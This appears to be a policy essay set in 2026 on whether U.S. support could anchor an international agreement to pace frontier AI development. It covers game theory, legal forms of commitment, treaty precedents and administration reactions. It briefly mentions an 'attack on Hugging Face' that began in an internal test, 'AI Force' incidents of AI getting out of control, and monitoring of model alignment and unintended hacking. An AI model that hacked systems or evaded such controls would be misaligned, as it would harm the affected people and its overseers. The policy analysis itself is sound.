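Both states would rather pace together than race together. But if B paces, A gets 5 for racing and 4 for pacing, and if B races, A gets 2 for racing and 0 for pacing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't change these numbers, so A would race even if it were certain that B would keep its promise.

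Now suppose that when one state races alone, the other has a probability *d* of catching it in time to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. The expected payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 5 − 3*d*, and the expected payoff from pacing alone rises from 0 to 2*d*. If A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are:

- from pacing, 4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*)
- from racing, (5 − 3*d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

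Pacing is at least as good for A when *p* ≥ 2(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*). If *d* is below one third, this threshold is above 1, so A won't pace even if it is certain that B will. At *d* = 0.5, A will pace if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do so. At *d* = 0.8, a likelihood of about 22% is enough, because A would probably catch a cheating rival before losing much.

Gan's model is more complex but requires almost the same minimum chance of detection. His payoffs are 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for an undetected secret advance, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival pulls ahead, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. In both games, the minimum is the extra payoff from getting away with cheating divided by what a cheater loses if caught. However, this minimum is enough only for a state that feels certain the other will comply, and Gan notes that racing by both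 sides remains an equilibrium. It also doesn't make anyone safe, because a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. With a 50% chance of detection, a state with Gan's payoffs would need only one-third confidence that the other side will comply, compared with two thirds in the simpler game, because being left behind hurts less.

Cooperation can also be possible without detection. In the original table, there is no chance of catching a cheater. If racing alone is worth 3 there instead of 5, perhaps because a government thinks it might lose control of what it builds, each state prefers to pace if the other paces and to race if the other races. This is an assurance game. Pacing gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* and racing gives it 2 + *p*, so A will pace if *p*, the probability that B paces, is at least two thirds. A promise can matter here because A wants to keep its side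 of the agreement if it believes that B will.

An endorsement raises *p*, while verification lowers the *p* a state needs before it will pace. Suppose that in the original game Beijing thinks Washington is 40% likely to pace. Beijing would pace only if it had at least a two-thirds chance of catching a cheat. If a convincing American endorsement raised its estimate to 70%, a chance of just under one half would be enough. But the endorsement gives Washington no evidence about what Beijing will do, so Washington would still need a separate reason to expect Beijing to pace.

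With the same numbers, tying hands may work better than sinking costs. Beijing may not know whether the American government is sincere and values racing alone at 3, or is tempted and values it at 5. If a signal persuades Beijing to pace, the sincere government paces too and gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. The tempted government races and gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3. The tempted government would therefore accept a larger upfront loss to send the signal, so no such loss could tell the two apart. A penalty above 1 for breaking the promise would be more useful, because it would bring the tempted government's payoff from racing alone below the 4 it gets from pacing. That government would then rather keep its word, provided that somebody can impose the penalty.

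### Which game the governments are playing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) and *The Manhattan Trap* disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country measures its security by its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how hostile the two are. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. The measure leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, so in the model that danger gives neither country a reason to hold back.

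*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives that danger much more weight and concludes that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. If so, states could cooperate even with verification that is far from perfect. *Pacing the Frontier* warns about pressure not to slow down unilaterally. That warning is consistent with either view, because a state that paces alone gets the worst payoff in both games.

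Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the kind of game depends on the circumstances. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varied how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader was, how much the winner would gain and how uncertain everyone was about building superintelligence. If both countries fear catastrophe enough, they pause without any persuasion. If they fear it too little, they race, most readily when they are nearly level. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and here an American endorsement could change the outcome.

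Roussel and colleagues also found conditions under which the leader pauses for its own safety and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. This would be a problem for an agreement anchored by U.S. support, because even if Washington were sincere and Beijing believed it, that support would show Beijing that it had such a chance.

### What the game leaves out

The game has only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that very few countries have the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence. More players would make trust harder. Suppose a state's pacing agreement with four others would fail if any one of them didn't comply, and each is independently 90% likely to comply. The chance that all four comply is about 66%, just short of the two thirds required in the assurance game.

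The payoffs also hold only if both governments know how dangerous racing is and agree about it. If Washington sees a serious threat and Beijing thinks it is exaggerated, their payoffs differ, and a promise that would satisfy one may not restrain the other. Some uncertainty can help cooperation, however. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, moderate uncertainty about whether a sprint can succeed makes both countries more willing to pause.

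A winner-take-all prize would have a larger effect. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 5, the minimum chance of detection would rise from one third to three quarters. Good verification can reduce the prize as well as the chance of winning it. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the expected value of defecting.

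Finally, the states play the game only once, whereas a real agreement would last for years, which could give trust time to grow. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that verification might mainly establish initial trust, which would increase as the states watched each other comply. Schelling likewise thought that parties could create trust by dividing one big bargain into a series of small ones, so that nobody would want to lose the later ones by cheating on an early one. This favours starting with a modest step, such as joint tests of monitoring equipment.

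But in Gan's model a country that cheats later in the pause can also catch up faster, because the countries stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 if it waited two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, although the gap between the countries' AI models looks the same. Members of an agreement that starts small therefore have to build trust and improve monitoring faster than they build data centres, or limit the data centres too.

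### The argument in four premises

U.S. support can anchor a pacing agreement only if four premises are true. Belief and checking can partly make up for each other. If the effort turned out not to need U.S. support, other states might still bring about a slowdown, but the United States would not have anchored it. The premises follow, each with what seems to be the strongest objection to it.

1. Other governments would believe U.S. support, and it would last. A new president can abandon a predecessor's promise, so a rival has to plan for the next administration as well as the current one.
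2. The effort needs U.S. support. Other governments and independent researchers could develop many of the tools without Washington, and some countries might join more readily if one of the two main competitors were not in charge.
3. China would answer in kind. The country that is behind may gain most by praising restraint in public and using the leader's slowdown to catch up.
4. The parties could check compliance well enough. A country could secretly improve its algorithms on hardware that it had honestly declared.

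## The forms an endorsement can take and how long each lasts

U.S. support can anchor an agreement only if other governments believe it will last. Their confidence depends partly on the legal form of that support, because a president can quickly reverse some forms, while others involve Congress. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, sets out the main options. The table ranks six forms from weakest to strongest.

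| Form | Who makes it | Effect abroad | Effect on AI companies | Who can end it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | President | Political weight only | None | President, the same day |
| Joint communiqué or other political commitment | President or officials | Political weight only | None | President, the same day |
| Executive order with agency funding | President, with money from Congress | No promise to other states | Only through powers agencies already have | President, the same day; Congress, by withholding money |
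| Sole executive agreement | President | Binding in international law | Very limited | President, after any notice period |
| Agreement approved by ordinary legislation | President and a majority of both houses | Binding in international law | Full, if the law includes rules and penalties | Usually the president, after any notice period; only Congress can repeal the law |
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Binding in international law | Usually needs a separate law | In practice the president, after any notice period; only Congress can repeal the separate law |

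### From speeches to treaties

Unlike a speech, a political commitment has a text that another government has accepted. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, for example, 35 countries made promises about borders, human rights and scientific cooperation. Such promises can have moral and political weight, but they do not change existing law. Since 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress any non-binding instrument likely to significantly affect U.S. foreign policy, with exceptions for military and intelligence matters. Congress would therefore probably see a serious communiqué with China on AI, but would not have to approve it.

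An executive order fits awkwardly into the ranking because it instructs federal agencies and makes no commitment to other countries. But it can direct staff and money to a task, which a communiqué cannot. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also applied to companies, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require them to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

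A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. The United States ended its part in the Vietnam War with one in 1973. Other countries can treat such an agreement as binding, since international law does not distinguish it from a treaty. U.S. courts, however, have held that it gives way to federal statutes on matters the Constitution assigns to Congress. A 1961 law also generally forbids the government to promise militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a cap on commercial AI training would count as such a limit, but the more the government describes frontier AI as a weapon, the harder it may be for a president to agree to a cap alone.

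Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary legislation after the president negotiates it, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), or authorise it in advance. Treaties have become rare by comparison. The Senate approved only 19 during the Obama administration, according to Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. *Samsons or Methuselahs* cites failed attempts to win Senate consent to conventions on disability and the law of the sea.

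### What would bind an American company

A promise between governments does not by itself limit what Anthropic or OpenAI may train. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that American courts apply a provision of an agreement as law only if it is self-executing, meaning it needs no further legislation, or if a statute has put it into effect. Lower courts have found that spending money under a treaty requires an act of Congress, and have suggested the same for creating crimes. One judge wrote in 1925 that treaties were "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". A pacing treaty with prison terms for secret training runs and a budget for inspectors would therefore need a statute as well as approval by two-thirds of the Senate. The United States followed this route with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress wrote into criminal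 law in 1998.

The statute could also outlast the agreement. A president can leave a treaty but cannot repeal a law, so a statutory limit on training would continue to bind American companies until Congress repealed it. An unwilling administration could enforce it weakly, but investors and company lawyers would still have to take it seriously.

Congress would probably include a clause that lifts the limit if another party cheats, since it would be unlikely to want to restrain American companies after China had stopped restraining its own. If the president alone could decide that a party had cheated, the law would be little more durable than an executive order.

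### Bargaining with Beijing and Congress

American negotiators have to find terms that both the other government and their own legislature will accept. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one level and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other. Each country has a win-set, the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home. The two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

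Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how long a company must wait before using a new model to build the next one. One U.S. senator will accept a wait of at most one day, another at most two days, and so on up to 100. A 50-day wait would have 51 votes, enough for a simple majority. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, which would limit the wait to 34 days. If Beijing insisted on at least 40 days, a simple majority could approve a deal, but the Senate would reject a treaty. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, which would limit the wait to 41 days. Congress can avoid that obstacle by committing in advance to an up-or-down vote, as it did for trade agreements in 1974.

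A small win-set can help a negotiator. If Beijing would settle for 30 days, the Americans could truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything above 34. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the U.S. secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. But needing 67 votes also increases the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its promise because it can't get the deal ratified. He thought this made other countries warier of dealing with the Americans. A president can avoid a vote by making a political commitment instead, but then the other side has to worry that the next president will abandon it.

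Foreign demands can also strengthen a policy's domestic supporters. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Putnam concluded that the bargain was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already favoured what the others demanded. Company executives who support pacing could play a similar role in Washington. An agreement would probably need allies inside the Chinese system too, since Putnam's account of domestic approval also applies to countries that aren't democracies. For example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930.

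### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, asked why the text had no signatures. The State Department replied, in a letter quoted by Lawfare, that the deal reflected "political commitments" and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

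Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. He did not need Congress's approval to leave. He could also restore sanctions himself, because Congress had kept the sanctions laws in place and only let the president waive them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* explains.

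The remaining parties tried to preserve the deal's benefits for Iran, but Iran considered their efforts inadequate. According to the policy site Legis1, Iran first breached the limits in July 2019, 14 months after the American exit, and refused further monitoring under the deal in February 2021.

The "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions, part of the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, lasted longer. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Britain, France and Germany succeeded in September 2025. China, Russia and Iran objected that the three had stopped keeping the deal themselves, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) reports. The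 penalty therefore still worked more than seven years after the American exit, but it applied only to Iran, and no comparable penalty had deterred the United States from leaving.

Iran's delay gives some support to Keohane's view that arrangements can survive the conditions that produced them. A pacing agreement would probably break down faster. Iran could hope for a time that European trade would make up for American sanctions, but nobody could compensate China if American companies started racing again.

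### The Paris climate agreement

The Paris Agreement is legally binding, but each country chooses its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement in September 2016 without asking the Senate for a vote. His administration argued that existing law already gave him the authority to carry it out. The agreement entered into force on 4 November and had 112 parties a month later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Withdraw from the Paris Agreement?* (2016).

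Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on 20 January 2025. The three-year bar had expired, leaving only the one-year wait, and this exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

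No other country had followed the United States in leaving by then. Nicaragua and Syria joined within months of Trump's first announcement, and in September 2020 China set a goal of becoming carbon neutral before 2060. In November 2025, the remaining parties agreed on new climate decisions in Belém, Brazil, without an official American delegation.

This is good evidence that an international effort can survive without the United States, but weaker evidence that a limit on AI could. A country that keeps its Paris target does not fall behind in a race because the United States abandons its own, and it can lower its ambitions without leaving the agreement. The waiting periods also delayed the American withdrawal less in practice than the dates suggest. Trump said in his June 2017 speech that the country would stop carrying out the agreement that day, so the federal government had disowned it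 more than three years before the United States ceased to be a party.

A waiting period can still help if an election falls within it. Congress allowed the United States to join the World Health Organization in 1948 on condition that it could leave with a year's notice. Trump gave notice in 2020, and Biden cancelled it before the year was up. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, but this time no presidential election fell within the notice period, and the United States left a year later.

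### Whether a stronger form would last longer

Nyarko compared how long 7,966 U.S. treaties and executive agreements stayed in force, using official lists from 1982 to 2012. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after controlling for differences such as subject matter. He attributes this to the political effort of getting the Senate's consent, which a president is more likely to make for a promise he means to keep. Seeking that consent is therefore an example of what Fearon calls a costly signal.

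Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had ignored how long governments intended each agreement to last. Many executive agreements have an end date, and he counted those that expired on schedule as failures. In her sample, which included 76 agreements with U.S. participation, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to be temporary and to deal with unpredictable conditions. The objection seriously weakens Nyarko's comparison, although it does not show that treaties and executive agreements are equally reliable.

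Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas for a limited period. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent division would have been almost impossible to negotiate, but both sides could accept a temporary one. They revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Governments that cannot predict how quickly algorithms will improve have a similar reason to agree on limits for two years and then renegotiate them. But each party may spend the second year preparing to race in case the talks fail.

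Even a treaty would not stop a determined president from leaving it. When Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether he had the power to end it. In 2020, the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not require a president to notify it before leaving a treaty. Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* lists exits that the Trump administration had announced since 2017, including a 1955 treaty of friendship with Iran as well as the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal.

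Supporters of a quick communiqué could reasonably argue that a treaty isn't worth years of looking for 67 senators if the next president can leave it anyway. They could add that a weak promise may later become law. In 1969, a Senate committee complained of something similar, which it called "commitment by accretion", in which repeated presidential declarations about a country come to feel like a binding obligation.

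But governments cannot count on this happening in time. Under the Iran deal, the U.S. administration was supposed to ask Congress to end the sanctions by law after eight years, in October 2023. By then, the United States had been out of the deal for more than five years. Weak forms can also last without becoming stronger. The president sent the Senate a treaty on the maritime boundary with Cuba in 1978, and in 2023 the two countries were still applying it through temporary two-year agreements. Neither government had much to gain from breaking that arrangement, but a state might gain a great deal from breaking a pacing agreement.

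### Research on tools and limits on companies

The weaker forms of endorsement are probably enough for the tools that the July statement requests. An executive order could direct agencies to develop ways of detecting large training runs, and a political commitment could arrange joint tests with other governments. Congress would have to provide any substantial new money, including the funding that Fist and colleagues recommend for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the next president cancelled the programme, other countries could keep using any methods the researchers had published.

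An effective limit on frontier development would need a statute, because nothing weaker could reliably restrain the companies for long. The most practical form is probably a single act of Congress that approves an international agreement and sets the domestic rules, penalties and inspection powers. A treaty might carry more weight with China, but it would usually need the same statute, and 34 senators could block it. The agreement could run for two years at a time, and the act could require a vote of Congress to end the domestic limits early. A president could still leave the agreement and neglect enforcement, but could not lawfully release the companies from the limits without Congress.

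## What the U.S. government has supported and refused since 2025

The U.S. government has used several of these forms in its AI policy since 2025, but none yet to back an international pacing effort. The table groups the government's main acts and statements by form.

| Date | Act or statement | Form | Bearing on pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration | Political commitment withheld | Objects to a focus on safety |
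| 2025, expanded June 2026 | Pax Silica | International partnership | Secures supplies for building more AI |
| February 2026 | Speech in New Delhi against global governance of AI | Official statement | Rejects common international rules |
| 2026 | Refusal to back the International AI Safety Report | Official backing withheld | Keeps its distance from a shared account of the risks |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on testing frontier models | Executive order | Voluntary tests before release, no control over development |
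| June 2026 | Temporary ban on two Anthropic models | Existing export control law | Shows that the government can block a model |
| 13 September 2026 | Trump's rejection of a slowdown | Presidential statement | Refuses pacing outright |
| 19 September 2026 | "AI Force" | Presidential announcement | Deals with incidents once they happen |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Company pledge that the president also signed | Audits of safety controls, no limit on pace |

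### Refusals abroad

In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Vice President JD Vance explained the American position in a speech there, calling for less preoccupation with safety and more attention to AI's opportunities, which he thought "excessive regulation" could squander. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributes Britain's refusal partly to its alignment with the United States and partly to its existing preference for lighter regulation than the European Union's. If that is right, the United States influenced another government's decision, but in a way that made international agreement harder. Britain might have refused anyway, and an ally is much easier to influence than a rival.

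The United States also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. Backing it would have created no obligations, so it was about the least demanding way to support international work on AI safety. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence of U.S. reluctance to support such work than a refusal to sign a treaty would have been.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), his speech covered "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The administration wanted to supply allies with AI technology rather than write rules with them. The summit's declaration stressed voluntary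 measures led by industry, whereas the declaration from the first summit, held in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on safety. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the newer text fitted the Trump administration's position. To support pacing, the United States would therefore first have to reverse a trend it had welcomed.

The administration builds coalitions when it supports their purpose. In 2025 it announced Pax Silica to bring together the countries that are home to the most advanced technology companies, and it expanded the project in June 2026. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) lists reliable supply chains and meeting the demand for energy, minerals and hardware among its aims. The administration therefore has the diplomats and is in the habit of convening other governments on AI, but this partnership is meant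 to help its members build more.

That summer all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for a first dialogue on governing AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* contrasted such meetings with U.S. federal policy, which was voluntary, centred on security and aimed mainly at AI adoption.

### Testing models before release

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a process for testing AI models that a pacing scheme might reuse. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main U.S. electronic spying agency, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".

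A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count under the scheme. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and the section explicitly covers their development as well as their release.

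A pacing agreement would also need a threshold, an agency to test models against it and a way for companies to report unfinished models. But this threshold is based on skill at hacking, and a pacing scheme aimed at automated research would need one based on skill at AI research. The tests are also secret, so a foreign government could not tell whether an American model had crossed the threshold, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept the NSA's word for it. Like any test before release, the 30-day window does not slow development.

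The same month, the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Officials had to use export control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of June, some people in the industry were wishing for the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. They had counted on the administration to leave them alone and now faced a proposed system for vetting their models.

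The ban is the best evidence that the U.S. government could quickly restrain a frontier company if it wanted to. But export control law is a poor basis for pacing because it governs who may receive a technology and applies much less to what a company trains domestically for its own use.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, which Fist and colleagues wanted Congress to fund, might be a more acceptable partner for foreign inspectors than the NSA. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, formally an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns at home about the centre's independence. A foreign government would have more reason to worry, because it would have to rely on the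 centre's findings about American companies that the White House wants to win.

### The replies to the calls for pacing

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September. Altman, xAI head Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen". He also said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

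Trump was blunter on 14 September, when he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in front of a conference audience in Los Angeles. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. On 19 September he promised to do nothing that might stifle AI, but also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control. He thereby conceded that such incidents need a government response. A body that acts after an incident does not slow AI development, but it could collect the kind of information that governments might later share.

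Kratsios answered the companies on Fox News on 20 September, saying that if they believed they were building something unsafe, they should just stop, and that they did not need anyone to force them. He said the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, adds that he considered it essential to talk to China about avoiding shared risks. Later that month, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

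By then Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that this contrasted even with the position of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Within a week Trump's administration had denied the danger, created a body to deal with it and called for talks with a rival about it. A foreign government would find it hard to tell which of these would guide American conduct. The United States is also due to host the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where the administration would give up very little by including a sentence in favour of pacing tools, if it wanted one.

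### The administration's reasons

In June, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The worry is reasonable because the lead is so small. Suppose an American company needs four months to build each generation of its models, and a Chinese rival six months behind works at the same speed. If only the American company has to observe Amodei's proposed 90-day wait after each generation, and does nothing useful while it waits, it will finish its third generation after 18 months instead of 12, at the same time as the rival finishes its own.

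In practice the company would keep working during the wait, so its lead would last longer. But if both companies had to wait 90 days, the American one would still be six months ahead. The argument is therefore a strong one against slowing down alone, which the July signatories did not ask for, but much weaker against an agreement that both countries keep. The administration could reply that China would cheat, but that would be a reason to develop the verification tools.

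Trump also thought that winning would help to deal with the risks. This has some merit, because a country with a secure lead can be more careful than one with a rival just behind it. But the lead makes people safer only if the country is willing at some point to slow down and give up part of it. Trump has said that he wants to keep the lead, but he has not said when he would give up any of it.

The economic growth argument against pacing goes back to Vance's speech in Paris. The June order also opens with it, attributing American success to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. If AI is going to make the country much richer, every month of delay loses some of that wealth, including for people who never hear of a frontier model. But many of those gains would come from wider use of existing AI, which most pacing proposals would not restrict. Developing tools for a possible later slowdown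 would sacrifice even less growth. The argument is therefore strongest against the AI Futures Project's temporary pause or MIRI's halt, and rather weak against a research programme.

Another objection is distrust of the companies. Sacks wrote that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an established company shapes the rules so that newer rivals cannot catch up. He added that the companies' motives are not purely altruistic, because they face large claims for damages if their products enable a serious cyberattack. Karpf, who wants much stricter regulation than Sacks does, has a similar suspicion. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation that bankrupts the leading companies would not protect them from competition, so Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about what the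 proposed rules would do.

Sacks's version is more plausible, but it concerns who drafts the rules and does not show that the danger is imaginary. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had said the week before that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China. A government may reasonably discount what these companies say about regulation, but discounting what they say about their own systems is riskier because the government has few other sources.

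The advice to "just stop" is partly right, because Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed pretraining run show that a company can slow down somewhat without being forced. But Anthropic has done much less on its own than it wants the law to require. Kratsios also wants the U.S. government to discuss shared risks with China, presumably because neither government can remove those risks alone, but he did not apply the same reasoning to rival companies.

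### The White House Accord

Sixteen days after rejecting a slowdown in Ireland, Trump signed a safety agreement with six companies. He posted the two pages of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one of them filled with signatures, on his own social network. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

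1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
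4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer improves on monitoring releases. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, and controls that apply during training might have caught it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The Accord contains a weaker version of the first of Amodei's three steps and part of the second. The outside auditor resembles his embedded evaluators, but the text does not guarantee the auditor the access an employee would have. The companies will work on shared standards, but they did not agree to any limit on the rate of progress, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still let its newest model design the next one on the day it finished training. The third step, coordination with other countries,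 is missing. No foreign government or company signed, and the Accord gives foreigners no part in checking whether the Americans keep it. Amodei signed anyway, and about six weeks later he was asking Congress for a legal limit on the pace of AI development.

The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding", a phrase that is not in the text. He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Newsweek's commentary, quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally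 binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's criticism is more serious, because even an honest auditor can test only the controls a company has chosen to have.

The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. The administration has some informal power over the signatories. A company that dropped its audits would have to consider that the government had blocked two of Anthropic's models in June without a new law. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not specify its members or powers.

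The Accord is a weaker form of support than a communiqué with another country, because it gives no other government a promise that it could accuse Washington of breaking. It could still be useful later, because inspectors under an international agreement would find it easier to work in companies that already had monitoring teams and outside auditors. But foreign governments may wonder how firmly Washington would treat these companies. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fundraising committee that supports Trump. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

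The Accord also fits oddly with the reasons for rejecting pacing. In mid-September, Trump and Sacks argued that these executives' warnings could not be taken at face value, but two weeks later Trump's policy was to rely on the same executives to check themselves.

### Congress

Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. In mid-September, Garekar found that its leaders agreed something should be done but had no firm plans. Proposals ranged from rules on catastrophic biological or nuclear risks to a ban on superintelligent AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but did not want to lose the American edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, criticised the Republicans for letting members go home for the last part of the month.

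The public favors slowing AI development more than either party does. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll did not test whether this support would hold if China carried on, the question that most divides politicians.

Newsweek found an unusually broad consensus on AI legislation in Congress, driven by competition with China. That competition may build support for the tools pacing would need, even though it seems to work against pacing itself. A method of detecting large training runs would also help reveal what China is building, so a senator who would never vote to slow American companies might well vote to fund it. Gottheimer gave more direct support by backing the July statement. A limit on training would be much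 harder to pass than a research budget, because it would restrain American companies first and most visibly.

The administration has also tried to keep states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an inconsistent and costly set of state laws. Amodei, by contrast, would mostly let states go further than federal law. State laws could not anchor an international agreement, since a state cannot make a treaty, but they could require some of the reporting and auditing that an agreement would later need.

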